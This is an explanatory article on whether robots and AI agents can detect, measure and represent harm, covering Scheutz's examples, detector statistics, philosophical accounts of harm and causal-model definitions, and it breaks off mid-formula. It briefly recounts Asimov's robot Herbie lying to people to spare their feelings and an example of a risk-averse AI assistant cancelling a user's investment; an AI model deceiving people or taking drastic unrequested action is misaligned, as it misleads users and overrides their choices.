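# Can a robot know it has caused harm? How artificial agents detect, measure and represent harm

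## What a machine would have to know

Robots that clean floors, move goods through warehouses or drive passengers through cities can hurt people, and so can conversational programs that talk with millions of users. Whether a machine can tell that it has hurt someone is a question for robotics, safety engineering and machine ethics, which studies how moral considerations might enter a machine's decisions. A machine that recognizes harm can stop, call for help or act differently the next time. Recognizing harm is difficult because no sensor measures it. The machine has to infer from readings of force, light and sound that a person or an animal is now worse off.

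That reasoning is long even in a trivial case. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes a Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, standing still with a cat on top of it. The robot starts moving, quickly, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains an ankle. Scheutz, a computer scientist, made the case up, though he thinks it "not unlikely". To know what it had done, the robot would have to establish five things:

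1. Something happened. The motors started, as they do every day, and a weight left the lid. Nothing in a cleaning routine marks either as unusual.
2. The robot caused it. Cats jump off things unprompted, so this step needs a claim about what the cat would have done if the robot had stayed still.
3. It affected a living being. A cushion might have weighed as much as the cat and slid off at the same moment.
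4. The effect was bad for that being. Most of a cat's jumps end in a safe landing, and this one did not.
5. The badness lasted, or will appear later. A limp may pass within a minute, or the ankle may swell overnight, when the robot is back on its charger.

Each step draws on different evidence, so a machine can succeed at some and fail at others. The cat hurt its ankle after leaving the robot, so even a flawless touch sensor in the lid would have recorded only that a weight was no longer there.

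Scheutz adds two cases that raise different problems. In the first, a warehouse delivery robot stops abruptly because its obstacle-avoidance system has sensed a worker close by, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The robot could have good evidence of an impact with a person but has none that it caused the impact, since stopping was safe under its own rules. In the second, a robot doll called "My Real Baby" cries with such a realistic voice and face that the toddler playing with it cries too. No force passes between them. A microphone could pick up the child's crying, but that wouldn't establish whether a minute of tears is a harm, or whether any effect remains by evening.

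Writing in the mid-2010s about robots already in use, Scheutz says they are "blissfully unaware" of any harm they cause and so cannot learn from it. Most of his chapter is about how a robot should choose among actions once it has recognised that someone could get hurt. He explicitly leaves aside the perception needed to recognise this.

A machine can also cause harm by doing nothing, which makes causation harder to establish than in the example of the cat. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, describe a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from an incision. They argue that the robot caused the patient's later infection, because removing the sponge was part of a task it had begun. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible in the same way for a fall on the floor above, because it cannot prevent the fall, though it may still have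 to telephone for help. Hutler and colleagues conclude that designers must define a "sphere of responsibility" for each robot, based on its task and abilities. People have to set this boundary before the robot can apply it, because no sensor reading could supply it.

### Three senses of "know"

A machine might do better than the vacuum cleaner in three quite different ways, and everyday talk runs them together under the word "know".

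Detecting harm means signalling when someone has been harmed, and only then, accurately enough to be useful. Representing harm means having an internal state, such as a number, a rule or a predicted outcome, that stands for harm and guides what the machine does. Understanding harm means grasping why it matters, for instance why a sprained ankle is bad for a cat but a scratched lid is not bad for a vacuum cleaner. Philosophers disagree about whether anything without feelings could understand harm in that way.

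A machine can have one of these capacities without the others. A recorder may log a violent jolt that engineers read a month later; it has detected something, but the reading never affected its behaviour. A planning program may assign a heavy penalty to hurting people but have no sensor that would show it had hurt someone. Scheutz imagines a home-care robot that has both capacities. It aims to keep a bedridden patient's pain low, and when it notices pain in the patient's face, it offers to help find a more comfortable position. The patient asks for medication instead. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, and the connection is down. Scheutz presents the case as a moral dilemma, so he can assume that the robot has read the face correctly, but whether it could do so is most of the problem in asking what robots can know.

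Hutler and colleagues propose representing harm with a "harm ontology", a catalogue of the harms people are vulnerable to and what can cause them. One of the team is building it as a network of linked facts, in which an object is dangerous only in relation to a particular person's vulnerability. The team would also like robots to explain their actions. A physical therapy robot, for example, should avoid breaking a patient's bone and be able to give the harm to the patient as its reason. Such explanations would be useful to a technician, but they would be weak evidence of understanding, since a program can print the right reason by looking it up in the catalogue.

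A machine can be quite safe without knowing about harm in any of these three senses. The philosopher James Moor, whose classification Scheutz borrows, calls any machine whose actions have ethical consequences an "ethical impact agent". A coffee maker that can scald its owner is one example. An "implicit ethical agent" has precautions built into its design, while an "explicit ethical agent" can identify and process ethical information about its situation. Scheutz puts the vacuum cleaner, the doll and the warehouse robot in the implicit class. Their safety depends on their designers having anticipated possible harms. The precautions fail in situations the designers did not foresee, and the machine then has no way to detect the failure.

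### Harm, injury and pain

In the widest sense, harm is a change or state that is bad for someone, though philosophers disagree about which changes count. Engineers use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, the cat's sprained ankle would count only as damage to property or the environment.

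The guide's 1999 edition used the phrase "physical injury", which survives in the 2013 entry for *harm* in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical and electronic terms. The guide's 2014 edition dropped the word "physical", which matters for conversational machines because it makes it easier to count a psychiatric injury as harm. However, "damage to the health of people", which appears in both editions, could arguably have covered psychiatric injury already. The guide also defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Designers need these terms to estimate what a product might do, but the terms don't provide a method for the product to work out afterwards what it did.

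Injury is damage to the body that medicine can describe, whether or not it hurts or shows. Not every physical effect is an injury. Hutler and colleagues point out that a Roomba that bumps someone's toe causes a moment's inconvenience, while a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly shopper's cane may cause serious injury. The robot might touch only the cane. Whether damage is acceptable also depends on context. A surgeon's incision is an acceptable part of an operation, but an accidental nick in an artery during that operation is not. Both are cuts in living tissue, and a force sensor on the blade would not be enough to tell them apart.

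The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) presented this wording, which replaced a 1979 definition and added the experiences that only resemble those associated with damage. Pain can therefore occur without injury, and injury without pain. According to IASP's notes to the definition, pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone, so even a probe in the nerve would not be enough to establish that someone is in pain, and a sensor in a robot's arm provides much less direct evidence. A person's own report should be respected, but a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain, so the absence of a report does not rule it out.

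Psychological harm is lasting damage to a person's mental health or functioning, as distinct from passing distress. Scheutz counts the toddler's tears as emotional harm. Under this narrower definition they are distress, and would become psychological harm only if an effect persisted, such as a fear that disturbed the child's sleep for months. The doll could not tell from the sound of crying whether that would happen. Hutler and colleagues also list emotional harms and dignitary harms, which are injuries to a person's standing in the eyes of others. The victim of a dignitary harm may not be in the room when it occurs.

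### Checking a detector

Nobody can measure harm directly, so engineers measure a proxy in its place, such as the force of an impact or the movement of a facial muscle. They check the proxy against ground truth, which is an independent finding such as a doctor's diagnosis or, for the cat, a vet's. They can't be more certain of a detector's quality than they are of the ground truth used to check it. An X-ray is usually good enough for a broken bone. The best available check for pain is the person's own report, and for a harm that takes months to appear, there may be no check at all when the machine needs one.

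Even with perfect ground truth, a detector that sounds accurate can be nearly useless when harm is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the detector catches, specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly passes over, and positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real cases. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 10,000 contacts with people, 10 of which injure someone, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On average, it would catch 9 of the 10 injuries but also raise about 500 false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of about 1.8%.

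| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Nobody injured | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The detector catches 9 of the 10 injuries. It also raises an alarm at 5% of the 9,990 harmless contacts, which makes about 500 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is therefore 9 divided by roughly 509, or under 2%. The specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9% to bring that value up to one half. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 99.9% of these contacts.

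The result depends heavily on how common injuries are where the robots work. If one contact in ten injured someone, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three would be real. Researchers often arrange for the cases of interest to be common in a laboratory, so a sensitivity or specificity measured there is a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in a shop or on a street. How much the false alarms matter depends on the response to them. Needlessly asking five hundred people whether they are hurt would be a nuisance, but sending them all ambulances would be a serious cost.

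The second problem in the table is the one injured person for whom the detector raised no alarm. Finding that person would mean examining about 9,500 people the detector hadn't flagged. A company that has a doctor examine only the flagged people will confirm nine injuries, hear of no others, and conclude that its detector catches every injury.

### Asimov's robots

Several of these difficulties appeared early in fiction. Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects stories about robots that obey a First Law that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The law first appeared in "Liar!", a 1941 magazine story about what counts as harm.

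Herbie, a robot that can read minds because of some manufacturing accident, has been telling people what they want to hear. It has falsely assured the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that his director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned. Calvin is the first to see why the robot lied, and she explains it to Bogert and Lanning using the First Law. Bogert recites the law, and when she asks him what kind of harm it means, he says any kind. She asks whether that includes hurt feelings, a deflated ego and the loss of one's hopes. Lanning starts to object, "What would a robot know about--", and stops, because this robot can perceive all of them directly.

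Herbie can read minds, so it doesn't have to infer what people feel, as every real machine must, but it still fails. Its lie to Calvin pleased her at the time and hurt her badly later, when the colleague told her he was getting married. Herbie had gone by what people felt when they asked, and couldn't tell from that how they would feel once they found out. The law also gives Herbie no way to rank one hurt against another. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the robot's assembly, but learning it from a machine would wound their pride. Calvin keeps repeating to Herbie that it will hurt them whether it tells them or not, until the robot collapses.

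"Little Lost Robot", another story in the book, is about false alarms. Technicians at a space station must sometimes work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to affect them, and whenever they do, the nearest robot rushes in to drag them out. The robots argue that a person might forget to leave in time. A long enough stay would be dangerous, but the station has had only two accidents, neither of them fatal. Work cannot continue until someone clears every robot from the area, and in somewhat stronger fields the radiation destroys the robots' brains as they enter. So the government secretly orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. These robots let the technicians work, but their law would also allow them to stand by while a person came to harm.

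## Philosophical accounts of what harm is

Bogert, in Asimov's story, says that the First Law covers any kind of harm, but he doesn't say what the kinds have in common. Philosophers have proposed at least five answers. They would agree that the cat with the sprained ankle was harmed, but they disagree about why. Some would say it was harmed because the ankle was sound a minute earlier, others because it hurts now, and others because it would still be sound if the robot had not moved. An observer would need to find out something different to apply each answer.

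| Account | Someone suffers harm when | What an observer of the cat must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Setback to interests | something they have a stake in goes worse than it would have | what the cat has a stake in, and how that would have gone |
| Counterfactual comparative | they are worse off than they would otherwise have been | how the cat would have fared if the robot had stayed still |
| Temporal | they are worse off than before | the cat's condition before and after |
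| Non-comparative | they are in a state that is bad in itself | the cat's condition now |
| Event-based | they lose a basic good, or something keeps them from gaining one | whether the cat lost the use of a leg, or something stopped it recovering |

### The five accounts

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined harm as the "thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) explains that people have an interest in something when they are better or worse off depending on how it fares. Examples include health and freedom from interference. Feinberg held that hurts and offences are unpleasant but become harms only if they impede an interest. The toddler's tears over the crying doll would count as harm only if they interfered with something such as sleep. An observer therefore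 has to learn what a person's interests are, and asking may not be enough. Diberardino and colleagues point out that people who have adapted to bad conditions may not notice a setback that others would find obvious.

The counterfactual comparative account keeps Feinberg's comparison but drops the talk of interests. It holds that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states this in terms of possible worlds: the event harms a person if they fare better in the world most like ours in which it does not happen. The account applies to animals and unconscious people as easily as to healthy adults, and to a falling boulder as well as to a push. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five objections, including that the account finds many harms where there is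 only one. The account is difficult for an observer to apply because only one of the two histories takes place. The observer has to infer the other from knowledge of how such things usually go. Formal versions, such as the one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), express this knowledge as equations.

Another objection to the account bears on harm detectors. In an example from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked that belief, it would have been because Robin was not in pain. Robin would then have been better off, so the account counts the belief as harming him. By the same reasoning, a perfect alarm would harm the person whose injury it detected. A real alarm would not, because comparisons of this kind normally hold the past fixed, according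 to the philosopher David Lewis, whose rule Hanna discusses. The injury would therefore still have happened without the alarm. Johansson and Risberg rule out this reply in their example by making the being incapable of error.

On the temporal account, people suffer harm if they become worse off, in some respect, than they were before. An instrument can make this comparison fairly easily, but the account fails when someone blocks a recovery. Johansson and Risberg imagine a boy, Bamm-Bamm, who is getting over a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is exactly as well after taking the drug as he was before, so readings from the two times would match.

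Judith Thomson tried to rescue the account by counting a drop in someone's chance of improving as itself a worsening. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, replies that people want a chance of recovery for the sake of the recovery, so the chance is not part of being well off. He proposes that something can also harm a person by keeping a benefit from them and leaving them badly off. On this view, warming a room harms a man if it makes his cold last another day, but not if he is healthy and the warmth only stops a pill from turning him into a bodybuilder. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* also combines two conditions, the loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being.

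Non-comparative accounts define harm by the state a person is in. Gardner (2014) specifies that the badness of this state must not derive from a comparison with another state the person would or could have been in. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, proposes that anyone who causes another person pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death harms them. Seana Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that severely conflicts with, or is far removed from, what a person wills.

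Non-comparative accounts of harm are appealing partly because of a puzzle about birth. Suppose parents conceive a child who will have a painful disease but a life worth living, and they would have had a different, healthy child if they had waited. The first child would then never have existed, so it is hard to say that this child is worse off than it would otherwise have been. A non-comparative account can still count the disease as a harm.

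An observer can apply such an account by examining the person, without knowing their history, which comes closest to what a sensor can do. But an observer who looks only at the person's present state can miss a harm or count a benefit as one. A genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has suffered harm, but a doctor who had never met her would find an ordinary mind. Rabenberg imagines a magician who replaces someone's torn-off arm with one that aches and often goes numb. The magician caused the patient to have a bad arm, but he did the patient good. Harman answers cases like this by saying that a benefactor merely prevents a worse state. Rabenberg thinks that answer fails here because the magician created a new state, the aching arm.

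We also can't tell from a person's bad state who is to blame for it. In an example from Thomson, a villain throws acid in someone's eyes, and a bystander neutralizes it in time to leave the victim with dim vision instead of blindness. Both helped to cause the dim vision, but only the villain did harm.

Matthew Hanser holds that harm is an event in which a person loses a basic good, such as sight or intelligence. He also recognises derivative harms, in which something keeps a person from gaining such a good. His account covers both the genius and Bamm-Bamm, and an observer applying it needs a record of what happened to each good. Rabenberg objects that the account counts too many things as harm. He describes a dying patient with a paralysed little finger who asks for a pill that cures her completely, except that wiggling the finger will always hurt slightly. The only other pill would have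 given her a perfect little finger but left her paraplegic. Taking the first pill kept her from gaining a painless finger, so on Hanser's account her cure also harmed her.

### When something worse was about to happen

Preemption occurs when one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage or more. In Rabenberg's example, Jim breaks a man's arm, and if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The man is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account Jim did not harm him. If benefit works in the same way, Jim benefited him. An observer who saw only Jim breaking the arm would call it harm, and on this account would be mistaken because of what Joe would have done. The before-and-after comparison gives the expected result that Jim harmed the man, since the arm was whole and is now broken.

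Klocksiem and Hanna reply by distinguishing harm in some respect from harm overall. They apply this distinction to Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harms him in one respect, because it hurts. Hanna adds that the heart attack also belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of the rest of his life. But it need not harm him overall, since he had only moments left. If Batman had known that he was about to die either way, he would have had little reason to care which killed him, except for the pain.

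Bradley accepts that the reply is somewhat plausible there, but thinks it fails in a case he takes from Alastair Norcross. Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher, Phil. Without his anger-management training, Knight would have dismembered Phil. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefits Phil overall, which almost nobody would accept.

Hanna changes the comparison for free acts. Knight's basic intention was to hurt Phil, and he could have refrained, so the right comparison is with a world in which Knight does not try to hurt Phil. This gives the expected verdict, but the observer now has to discover Knight's intentions as well as what would have happened. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that Hanna's defence fails, and that preemption and the problem of withheld benefits have the same source in the counterfactual account.

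### Withheld benefits

Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. But the account can't simply exempt every withheld benefit, because a thief who steals a patient's medicine on its way to her, so that she dies, has harmed her by keeping a benefit from her.

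Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin a little. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin, and did so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so the Joker's meddling would be harmless if the change of mind were. Readers who think losing some golf clubs is too trivial to count as harm can set a minimum size for harms.

Klocksiem tried to avoid the conclusion with a simpler case, in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Archie probably never firmly intended to give it away, so even if he had not changed his mind at that moment, Jughead would probably not have received it. Hanna responds with a variation in which a fashion critic mocks the hat and Archie begins to worry that Jughead won't like it. Here the intention may have been firm, and the account does imply that Jughead is harmed. The verdict depends on how firm Archie's intention was, which nobody could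 learn by watching Jughead.

A decade later Klocksiem (2022) still ranked this among the most serious challenges to the account. He proposed distinguishing whether there is harm from whether an agent has done harm, but *Doing Harm*, by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, raises three sets of problems for this distinction. Hutler and colleagues want designers to define a robot's "sphere of responsibility", which would avoid the dispute in practice by settling beforehand which benefits the robot owes to whom.

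### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley concluded that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He set seven requirements for a theory of it. The theory should fit the clear cases, apply to different kinds of beings, and find a common core in all harms. It should not assume that harming is wrong or that any particular theory of well-being is true. It should also make harm something worth caring about for oneself and something that moral rules could sensibly forbid. He judged that the counterfactual account faced counterexamples that seemed fatal and that no rival had gained acceptance. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and compared it to chemistry's discarded idea of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

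Johansson and Risberg reply that a good definition was available all along: an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being. They leave "adversely affects" unanalysed because they think people understand it well enough. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if another crash would otherwise have happened, and in the same way Jim harms the man whose arm he breaks, whatever Joe had planned. They concede that their definition may be less illuminating than its rivals. This is a serious drawback for an observer, because someone who doubts whether an event harmed a person will usually also doubt whether it adversely affected them.

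Norcross replaces the plain verdict that an act harmed someone with comparisons, such as that the act left a person worse off than a second act would have and better off than a third. A machine that could list its options might be able to report that braking late left a pedestrian worse off than braking early would have and better off than not braking, without deciding whether it had done harm. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, criticizes Norcross's view and defends the standard account, which allows the plain verdict. Neil Feit prefers to keep the counterfactual account and give harm a smaller role in ethics. Folland (2023), in *Feit on the normative importance of harm*, considers this defence unsuccessful.

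The accounts agree that an ordinary broken leg is a harm, because the leg was sound before the accident, is now in a bad state, and would still be sound if the accident had not happened. Their disagreements matter most for a machine in unusual situations, which its designers are also least likely to have anticipated.

### Death and harms nobody feels

Death is usually easy to detect, but it is hard to explain why it is a harm. *The harm of death*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, presents a puzzle that goes back to Epicurus: if death is painless and unexpected, nothing harms the victim beforehand, and afterwards there is no victim left to harm.

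On the counterfactual account, death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, a consensus has formed around this view. It is harder to explain why death is a harm on the other accounts. Philosophers usually assume that the dead have no level of well-being, so they can't be worse off than before. Being dead doesn't seem bad in itself either, and Johansson and Risberg object that some non-comparative accounts therefore imply that painless killing is harmless. Harman avoids this by including death on her list. Hanser treats death as the loss of a person's vital powers, but Rabenberg replies that nobody can lose something they cannot exist without.

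Nagel (1970), in *Death*, also held that death is bad for what it takes away, and he argued more broadly that people can be harmed by things they never experience. In one example, a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel thought this was a misfortune for the man even if he never found out. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way around. In a second example, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant. Most people would call this terrible for him, even though he does not mind. Nagel concluded that some goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances that may lie outside that person's body, mind or lifetime.

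Others hold that only experience matters. David Suits replied to Nagel in *Why Death is Not Bad for the One Who Died*, which Against Professional Philosophy's *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) treats as an important reply. Pomona College's *Death Notes for December 1* describes a class in which most students sided against Nagel, even about false friends who keep up the pretence. The teacher's notes compare their position to the view that smoking is bad only because of the cancer or pain it causes. On this view, a betrayal is bad only because of the misery it causes, and is harmless if it causes none. This explains reasonably well why people dread betrayal. It has more difficulty with the contented man, who feels no misery, although its defenders could say that he misses out on pleasures he would have had.

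The five accounts don't settle what counts as harm, because most of them leave open what well-being consists of. Suppose a stranger copies a patient's medical records, reads them and tells nobody. On Feinberg's account, this harms the patient because the patient had a stake in keeping the records private, but if only experience matters to well-being, the patient has not been harmed.

If Nagel is right, measuring the victim's body cannot reveal such a harm. The evidence is elsewhere, perhaps in a server's access log or in what the friends say after the man has left the room. Even if Nagel is wrong, measuring the body may not be enough. The stranger might be an employer who quietly turns the patient down for a job because of what is in the records. The patient then loses good experiences he would have had, but his pulse and face do not show the loss.

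### Harming and wronging

Whether someone was harmed and whether someone did wrong are separate questions. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* quotes Feinberg's definition of wronging as unjustifiable and inexcusable conduct that violates another person's right. A surgeon who cuts a consenting patient to save their life does no wrong, but the cut still harms the patient in one respect, which is a reason to look for a less invasive treatment. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence harms the attacker without wronging them. Earthquakes harm people but can't wrong anyone. Diberardino and colleagues add the case of an automated system that justifiably selects an employee for dismissal. The employee may suffer serious harm, but that alone doesn't establish that the company owes compensation.

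People do not reliably distinguish harm from wrongdoing. Hanna suspects that they are readier to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or badly meant, and that this distorts their judgement of cases like the golf clubs. Shiffrin imagines a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars, and denies that the loss harms her at all. Rabenberg thinks it harms her slightly, and that a theft of the same amount would also wrong her but would harm her no more. People's opinions of what was harmful are an imperfect check on a harm detector, because some of those opinions will probably be about blame.

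A trespass can wrong someone without harming them. If a walker lets herself into an empty cabin, rests for an hour and leaves everything as she found it, she has violated the owner's right. But the owner is no worse off, unless the intrusion itself counts as a setback to the owner's privacy. An observer couldn't detect the wrong by examining the cabin or the owner, and would have to know whose cabin it was and whether the walker had permission.

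## What causal models prove about identifying harm

To apply the counterfactual account, a machine would have to work out what would have happened otherwise. Computer scientists approach this problem with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. With these equations, they can prove what a machine could and could not learn about harm from its data.

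### Two treatments with the same death rate

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors would favour treatment 1 because everyone who dies after receiving it would also have died untreated.

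The causal model for this example gives each patient three hidden traits, which occur independently of one another. Half of all patients are robust enough to survive the disease unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The equations are short:

- An untreated patient survives if robust.
- A patient given treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant.
- A patient given treatment 2 survives if not allergic.

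Suppose a patient receives treatment 2 and dies. To work out what would have happened without it, we first use the death to update what we know about her. She must have been allergic, but we learn nothing from her death about whether she was robust, so the chance of that is still 50%. We then change the treatment to none, leave her traits as they were, and apply the first equation. She would have had a 50% chance of surviving. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, and so would certainly have died untreated, though a heart monitor would record the same thing in both cases.

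### Harm as a shortfall

Richens and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure. They compare the utility a person actually received, meaning a number for how good the outcome was for them, with the utility the same person would have received under a baseline action. The harm done by action $a$, in circumstances $x$ and with outcome $y$, is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

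Here $\bar a$ is the baseline action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced, and $U$ is the person's utility. The probability is the chance of each alternative outcome given what happened, which we calculated for the dead patient. To find an action's expected harm before taking it, an agent averages $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

The "max" ensures that only shortfalls count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the baseline is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because 10% of patients are both allergic and robust. It also saves the 40% who are neither, but this does not reduce its expected harm. Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way, as the average gain, and prove that an action's advantage in expected utility over the baseline always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3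 for both treatments (0.3 minus 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 minus 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them.

Their remedy is to have the agent maximize utility minus a weight times harm:

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. If $\lambda$ is 2, the agent will accept an extra unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least three units. The agent chooses treatment 1 at any positive weight.

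Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant finds a trade that would add 10 dollars to her return whatever the market does. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variable returns, never makes this trade. If its aversion is strong enough, it cancels her investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. It makes the trade if its aversion is strong enough, and otherwise multiplies her stake by 20, the most it is allowed.

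### Why a record of outcomes is not enough

Training an agent to treat certain outcomes as especially bad, for instance by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1, does not guarantee that it will avoid harmful actions when conditions change. Richens and colleagues call a score "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for every factual score there is some change of conditions after which maximizing the score can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. The proof assumes that the agent has a baseline and at least two other actions, and that none of them has a worst outcome better than another's best.

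Two invented pills illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose half of all patients recover untreated, and half recover on either pill. Whether a patient recovers on pill B is independent of whether they would have recovered untreated, so pill B harms a quarter of patients. In one world, pill A cures exactly the patients who would have recovered anyway, and harms nobody. In another, it cures exactly the other half, and so harms half of all patients. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual score must rank the pills the same way in both. An agent that prefers pill A therefore does needless harm in the second world, and one that prefers pill B does so in the first. An indifferent agent might pick the more harmful pill in either world.

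The theorem proves that a damaging change of conditions exists for every factual score, but not how likely such a change is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent maximizing utility minus weighted harm never acts in a strictly harmful way under any conditions, provided it knows the causal model for the conditions it is in. The agent would need to know which of the two worlds contained its patients, and it could not learn this from a trial that gave each patient one pill or none. The theorems therefore show that reliably avoiding harm requires counterfactual knowledge, but they don't show that a machine can get it.

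### The drug-dose demonstration

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a published model fitted to data from randomized trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. They used a dose of zero as the baseline and symptom improvement as the utility. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 0.2% less average improvement than the maximum halved the expected harm, and accepting 2% less cut it by 90%.

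The absolute amounts behind these percentages are small. With the parameters printed in the paper, the expected harm at 19.3 mg works out at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. The calculation leaves out side effects because the utility covers only symptoms. The harm figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which the trials could not observe.

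In the demonstration, a rule that penalizes variable results picks lower, less harmful doses, because results vary more at higher doses. But in a different population, where untreated patients' results vary widely and the drug reduces that variation, the same rule picks a dose that does more harm and less good than the dose with the best average result.

### Harm as a caused loss

Beckers and colleagues define harm differently. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for that person than a default utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

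Beckers and colleagues take their notion of cause from Halpern's work on actual causation. Under the simplest test, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Halpern's test counts more things as causes, because it lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we change the supposed cause. Beckers and colleagues use this to handle preemption, as when Batman's heart attack kills him just before the cannonball can. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that no cannonball killed him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

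The two definitions give different results for one of their own examples. An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is only 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car.

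If the baseline is to carry on driving, the car did not harm Bob under the formula of Richens and colleagues, because he got 0.5 and would otherwise have got 0. For Beckers and colleagues, the car did harm him. It did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury. If the default is that he is unhurt, both of their conditions for harm hold.

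The definition of strict harm adds a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off. The swerve fails this condition, so the manufacturer could admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified. Bob might reply that he would have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding this option to the model makes the swerve a strict harm. Under the other definition, the harm becomes 0.5 when "alert Bob" is the baseline. The car's computer could apply either definition perfectly and still get the wrong answer if its designers had left out an option.

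Richens and colleagues object that Halpern's test counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had gone in, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under Halpern's definition. Richens and colleagues prefer to specify which causal routes count. For the car, they could measure the "direct" harm of hitting the fence by ignoring its effect on the collision. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the person building the model too much freedom, because the method has no rule for choosing which routes to ignore.

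### Measuring and adding up harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend their definition to amounts. If an action caused outcome $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

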